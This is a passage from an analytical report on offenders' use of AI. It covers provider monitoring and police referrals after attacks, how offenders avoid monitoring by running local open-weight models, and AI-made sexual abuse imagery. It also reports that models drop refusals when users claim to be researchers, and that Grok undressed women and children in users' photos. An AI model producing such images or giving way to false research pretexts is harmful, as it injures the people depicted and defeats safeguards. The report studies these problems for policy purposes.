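Ignorance of monitoring plausibly explains the Las Vegas case, since the sheriff was also unsure what AI companies could track. It can't explain why the Tumbler Ridge attacker returned after a ban. That attacker may have learned from the ban that OpenAI would do nothing worse than close an account. This would fit the Maryland finding that offenders were more likely to reoffend when their punishment was much lighter than the one they had faced.

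The Florida man may not have known that OpenAI could report him to the FBI, or he may have been too upset to care. As more of these arrests reach the news, more people will know that this can happen, and it should become easier to tell which explanation applies.

### The cases that investigators miss

Hosted chatbots may also appear more popular with attackers than they are because their use is easier to discover. Using ChatGPT leaves records with OpenAI as well as traces on the user's phone or computer, while using a local model leaves traces only on the user's own machine, which they can encrypt, wipe or destroy.

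Known cases could overstate how often plotters use hosted chatbots, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 70 plotters use a hosted chatbot and 30 use a local model. Police find signs of AI use on the devices of 40% of the hosted users, but only 20% of the local users, who tend to be more careful. Police then identify half of the remaining hosted users from providers' records. They would know of 49 hosted users and 6 local ones, so hosted chatbots would appear in 89% of known cases, although only 70% of the plotters used them.

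The distortion depends on how a case comes to light. After an attack, police usually seize the attacker's devices. A local model consists of a file of several gigabytes and a program to run it, and a competent search of an unencrypted laptop would probably find it. The Las Vegas police examined a laptop, a phone and a watch, so they would have had a fair chance of finding a local model if the attacker had also used one.

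The bias is much stronger in cases that begin with a provider's warning. If the Florida man had typed the same messages into a local model, OpenAI would have had nothing to report, and he might never have appeared in any count. A person who discusses an attack with a local model and then drops the idea will probably go undetected. Police statements can add to the uncertainty by mentioning "artificial intelligence" without naming a product, as in Montreal.

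Juelich's interviews are a partial check because they didn't depend on providers' records or police searches. She asked people directly, and they described commercial chatbots. This is good evidence that some organised and security-conscious users chose hosted models, at least in 2024, when the open-weight models that ran on a laptop were much weaker. The interviews can't rule out a shift to open-weight models since then. If the supporters who recommended local models in 2026 went on to use them, that use would be hard to detect.

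### What monitoring achieved

In Florida, monitoring led to an arrest before an attack, and in Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had a warning that it did not pass on. In Las Vegas, monitoring helped only after the attack. Hoodline's *Vegas Cybertruck Blast Outside Trump Hotel Puts Heat on AI* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI gave chat logs to investigators. Such records could show whether the attacker had help or whether another person planned something similar.

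Prevented attacks are probably the hardest of these outcomes to count. Police may have reason not to disclose how they learned of a plot, while journalists look for missed warnings after a deadly attack. Public cases could therefore make monitoring look less effective than it is. The number of reports from providers doesn't measure prevented attacks either, because some of the people reported would never have hurt anyone.

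The value of a chat log also depends on who can obtain it. OpenAI shared the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account with police once it found the account, but in October 2026 challenged an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

### When OpenAI tells the police

In the most serious cases, OpenAI uses set criteria to investigate a flagged conversation further before deciding whether the risk is imminent and credible enough to notify the police. After Tumbler Ridge, O'Leary said that reviewers no longer require a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company also promised Canadian police a direct point of contact.

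A looser rule will catch more people who are vague about their plans, but it will also raise more false alarms. ICCT's eleven plots span almost two years, or between one and two a quarter, while OpenAI made at least 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026. The two figures cover different places and kinds of violence, and a successful referral could keep a plot out of the public record. Even so, most referrals almost certainly concern something other than terrorism, such as threats to a former partner, and police have to work out which are urgent.

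In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would limit detailed information about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out, whatever the user's age or stated reason, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Tech Against Terrorism's tests had found that models often drop a refusal when a user claims to be a researcher, and a limit that ignores the stated reason addresses that weakness. ChatGPT will also apply stricter limits if recent chats contain warning signs of violence, and OpenAI is working to extend those limits to anyone it believes is under 18.

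Governments want more than voluntary rules. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reported that the province's attorney general also asked the federal government to change Canada's Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI. If companies can be liable for staying silent but not for reporting too much, they will have a strong incentive to refer doubtful cases to the police.

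More referrals would make a closed model riskier for plotters who fear arrest, and publicity about them could persuade some to follow the advice to use local models. The publicity would probably have less effect on someone like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, who had already seen that OpenAI monitored its users. Rijo reported that OpenAI will begin publishing regular safety reports in early 2027. Those reports would need to include how many referrals led to an arrest, how many the police dismissed, and how many involved users OpenAI had already banned for outsiders to be able to judge the policy.

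## AI-made sexual abuse imagery and the use of open models

Most known scammers, hackers and violent plotters used at least one hosted model that a company could monitor, but people who make sexual abuse imagery with AI turned early to models that nobody monitors. In September 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove such imagery from the internet, warned that offenders were using freely available software to make sexual images of children (Milmo, 2023, *Paedophiles using open source AI to create child sexual abuse content*). The warning came about a year after a developer first published the weights of a photorealistic image generator.

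Offenders also use AI to make sexual images of real adults without their consent. Most of the evidence about which models offenders use concerns images of adults, because legal and ethical restrictions keep researchers from studying such images of children.

### What analysts have counted

During one month in 2023, users of a single dark-web forum posted 20,254 AI-generated images, according to the World Childhood Foundation. IWF analysts assessed 11,108 of them and confirmed that 2,978 broke British law on child sexual abuse. Munoz Aroca (2023) reported in *Global collaboration needed as thousands of AI-generated child sexual abuse images emerge* that 2,562 of those were realistic enough to be treated as real under that law. These figures show that offenders could already make realistic abuse images in bulk, but they don't measure how common such material is among AI images generally, because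 the forum was dedicated to abuse material and the analysts assessed only some of the images.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) acted on 42 reports of AI-made child abuse imagery in 2023, according to its *AI-generated child sexual abuse*. It received 193 reports of realistic material in 2024 and 491 in 2025, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). AI material is still a small part of the IWF's work. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists 311,610 confirmed reports of all kinds, more than 600 for each one involving realistic AI imagery, though a single report can lead to many images.

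Counts of individual files show a shift from still images toward video in what offenders make. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586. Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos they saw that year.

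These figures don't record which model made an image. They cover only what analysts found, so they leave out offenders who make images at home and never share them.

### Which models offenders used

Two image generators released in 2022 offer a rough comparison of closed and open models. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April as a closed model. It had filtered explicit images out of the training data, and it checked both users' requests and the resulting images. In August, Stability AI published the weights of its own image generator, whose training data included explicit material and whose filter users could switch off. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, found no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people. Versions of Stability AI's model became common tools for making such images within months. Because the two models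 differed in training data as well as access, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of open weights.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It covers 41 days of posts, ending in March 2026, from one board of the anonymous forum 4chan. The researchers identified 24,105 sexual images and videos of real people and used a commercial detector to estimate which model made each one. Open-weight models accounted for at least 58% of the images the researchers could test this way and 74% of the videos. About 56% of the items showed people who were not celebrities.

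The detector's results are only best guesses, and the researchers left out partly altered photographs because the detector often mistook them for real ones. Open models are probably also overrepresented on the board, because many of its users ask strangers to make images for them, and anyone who had already got what they wanted from an easy hosted service would have no reason to ask.

A small group of people fulfils these requests, and the most prolific of them posted 780 items. As in the earlier case of a terrorist cell with one competent technician, a few people with the right equipment can serve many who lack it.

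### Why open models suited these offenders

Hosted services usually refuse requests for sexual abuse imagery. In January 2026 Reuters reporters asked several chatbots to make revealing or humiliating pictures of colleagues who had agreed to take part. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every time, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. A request for a sexual image of a child has no innocent explanation, whereas a hacker can claim to be testing a system with its owner's permission and a scammer's messages may look like ordinary business. Refusals are less dependable for images of adults, and people have got some non-consensual images from Google's and OpenAI's chatbots.

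Image models also run on ordinary computers. According to Cui and colleagues, a common image model needs 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, about a fiftieth of what GLM-5.2 needs in compressed form. Generating video takes about 24 gigabytes, and many people still can't afford hardware with that much memory.

Older models are good enough for still images. A family of models dating from 2022 made 42% of the images that Cui and colleagues could attribute to a model in 2026. Offenders can also judge an image at a glance, whereas a novice can't easily tell whether a model's instructions for a weapon are wrong. Open-weight models became good at video only recently. The IWF counted just 13 AI-made videos in 2024, which suggests that few offenders were using commercial video services before open-weight models improved.

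Offenders who make sexual abuse images of children have a lot to lose if they are caught. Britain's National Crime Agency told the IWF that police arrest nearly 1,000 people a month for online child sexual abuse of all kinds. AI companies also report this crime much more readily than other crimes, and OpenAI's reports of suspected child abuse material far outnumber its referrals to police. Under the earlier formula, such a high chance of detection and such a high loss from it should drive people to local models. The number of reports shows that many people still risk using monitored models, although one user can generate several reports.

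Finally, offenders helped each other. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 publicly shared models for making images of particular people, with nearly 15 million downloads since late 2022. Of the more than 2,000 that the researchers analysed in detail, 96% targeted women. Removing such models after release has limited effect. Cui and colleagues traced a large set of explicit models and found that the original host had deleted 63% of them at least once, yet all were still available elsewhere.

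People who use a local model can hide what they make from AI companies, but they risk exposing it to investigators when they share it in a forum. In early 2025, police made dozens of arrests connected to an international community with hundreds of members who dealt in AI-made child abuse imagery, according to Europol figures that Kamachee and colleagues cite.

### "Nudify" services

Many people who make sexual images of adults upload a photograph of a clothed person to a "nudify" website, app or chat bot, which returns a fake nude without their having to install a model. In September 2023, 34 such providers had more than 24 million visitors, according to research by the company Graphika cited by Kamachee and colleagues. Nudify apps have been downloaded more than 700 million times from the main app stores, according to Digital Watch's *Millions use Telegram to create AI deepfake nudes as digital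 abuse escalates*. Prices start at about six cents an image.

Kamachee and colleagues trace dozens of these applications to open-weight image models and the software that hobbyists built around them. But the customers are using a hosted service, and its operator can see every photograph they upload. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns* describes bots that display this material in public galleries, some of which reward users whose posts become popular. If someone uploads a classmate's profile picture, it may then circulate among strangers.

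Nudify customers therefore behave much like the scammers and plotters in earlier sections, who put convenience ahead of privacy. When mainstream companies refused their requests, nudify customers turned to a more permissive host, and few had reason to run a model themselves. Severe penalties seem to be what makes running one worth the effort, and until recently many countries did not punish people for making fake nudes of adults.

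Closing a popular site for AI-made sexual abuse images hasn't reduced the activity much. In spring 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a crime to publish such images, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for them, shut down. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) compared sections for fake or AI-made images on three other sites with those sites' ordinary pornography sections, which they used to estimate what would have happened otherwise. One site had 737 more posts a week than expected and 111 more new contributors, and the board on 4chan, another of the three sites, had about 3,300 more posts a week.

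Some of that increase probably had other causes. On the first site, the rise began in March, before the vote, around the time a British online safety law took effect. Better AI video models also arrived during 2025, which would have increased posting in the AI sections without affecting the others. Still, the study's findings suggest that the law and the closure together probably did not cause a large, lasting fall in posting on the remaining sites.

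### The Grok episode

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on Musk's social network X, where users can publicly ask it to alter pictures. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in other people's photographs, and it usually did, with no tricks needed to get around its safeguards.

Interest in Grok's images rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk posted one of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, of which an estimated 1.8 million or more were sexualised images of women.

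The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 Grok images from an 11-day period and judged 65% to be sexualised, which implies about three million over that period. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000, though sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Both counts included people in swimwear or underwear, and some adult performers had asked Grok to alter their own pictures, so not every image counted was abusive.

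Around 8 January, X limited image generation to paying users, and on 14 January it announced that nobody could use the account to put real people in revealing clothing. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website.

| What researchers measured | Before the restrictions | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the X account's images showing people in minimal clothing | About half (25 December–1 January) | Under 10% (13–14 January) |
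| Share of the X account's images made for verified users | 22% | Almost all |
| Reuters requests that the Grok chatbot fulfilled | Not tested | 45 of 55 (14–16 January); 29 of 43 (27–28 January) |

The first two rows come from *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics. If verified users had kept requesting as many images as before, the two changes together would have cut the number of revealing images on X by about 96%. Nobody published a full count for the weeks afterwards, but Reuters also found that the flood of these images on X had stopped.

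#### What else could explain the fall

The restrictions were not the only possible cause. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, written between the two restrictions, predicted that the requests would probably fade as the trend passed. Governments had opened investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, which may have frightened some users. The paywall also changed who was asking, and people whose payment details X holds may be more cautious.

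The timing makes it hard to attribute the drop to either restriction alone. AI Forensics took its second sample as X was announcing the ban on revealing images, so either xAI had introduced the block before the announcement or something else had already lowered the share.

Grok's app offers a partial check on these explanations because it faced the same publicity as the X account but not the same block. In mid-January, the app still fulfilled 82% of Reuters' requests. The later figure of 67% could be lower by chance. xAI had evidently not made Grok itself refuse such requests, so the block probably caused much of the change on the X account. But Reuters tested only how the app responded to its reporters and did not measure how many people were using it.

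#### Whether users moved

Users could easily have moved from the public account to the private app, but there are no figures for how many did. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, often far more explicit than anything on X. The IWF had found that people were using the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-made content, including fake images of well-known women, was still on Grok's platform.

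There is no good measure of movement to open-weight models either. Cui and colleagues began collecting posts two weeks after the second restriction, so they have no earlier figures for comparison. They found about 590 sexual items a day on the forum, whereas Grok had been posting around 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. The forum's images were more explicit, and the forum is only one of many places to find such images. Still, most of Grok's users had probably never made such pictures before and took part because it required only a short public reply. Research on displacement suggests that casual users like these are the least likely to look for a substitute.

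The block on X therefore probably prevented a great deal of public humiliation, even if committed users carried on in private. As of October, British regulators had not decided whether X broke the law by allowing the images. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) had been narrowed to X's duties on illegal content and could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

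### Whether hacking and fraud could follow

The conditions that led makers of abuse imagery to open models hold only partly for other crimes:

| Condition | Abuse imagery | Hacking | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream hosted services refuse | Usually, with Grok the main exception | Inconsistently, though the newest closed models are stricter | Rarely, because most requests look ordinary |
| A useful model runs on an ordinary computer | Yes for images; video needs a costly graphics card | Not for long automated attacks | Yes |
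| Older models are good enough | Yes for images | Only against poorly defended systems | Yes for most messages |
| Discovery brings severe punishment | Yes for images of children; it varies for adults | Depends on the country | Usually just a lost account |
| Offenders share altered models or tools | Yes | Yes | Yes, though they trade accounts more |

Fraud already meets the two technical conditions, since open-weight models are cheap and adequate for it, yet fraudsters mostly stay with commercial models. Evidently, people don't switch unless they also face refusals or seriously fear being caught. Fraudsters would be more likely to change their behaviour if AI companies routinely passed their details to banks and police instead of only closing their accounts. Stricter refusals would have less effect, since a provider can't easily refuse to translate a friendly message.

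Hackers are closer to switching to open-weight models, because Anthropic's strictest models already seem to put them off and several hosts offer open-weight models that rarely refuse. Hackers who are refused would follow the example of nudify customers and first go to one of those hosts, as some already have. Running a model locally would appeal mainly to hackers who live where police might arrest them, and they would need a capable model that fits on affordable hardware. If models for home graphics cards continue to trail the best closed models by about a year, these hackers could have a model roughly as capable as the best of late 2026 by the end of 2027. Local models that can carry out long attacks would probably take longer to arrive, because small models lag most on long tasks.

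Unlike people who make abuse imagery, hackers also have a reason to keep paying for the best model. Companies can fix their software, so hackers who want to attack well-defended targets will keep needing better models. Once a model can produce realistic abuse imagery, it will always be able to, and the victim can do nothing to make the pictures less convincing.
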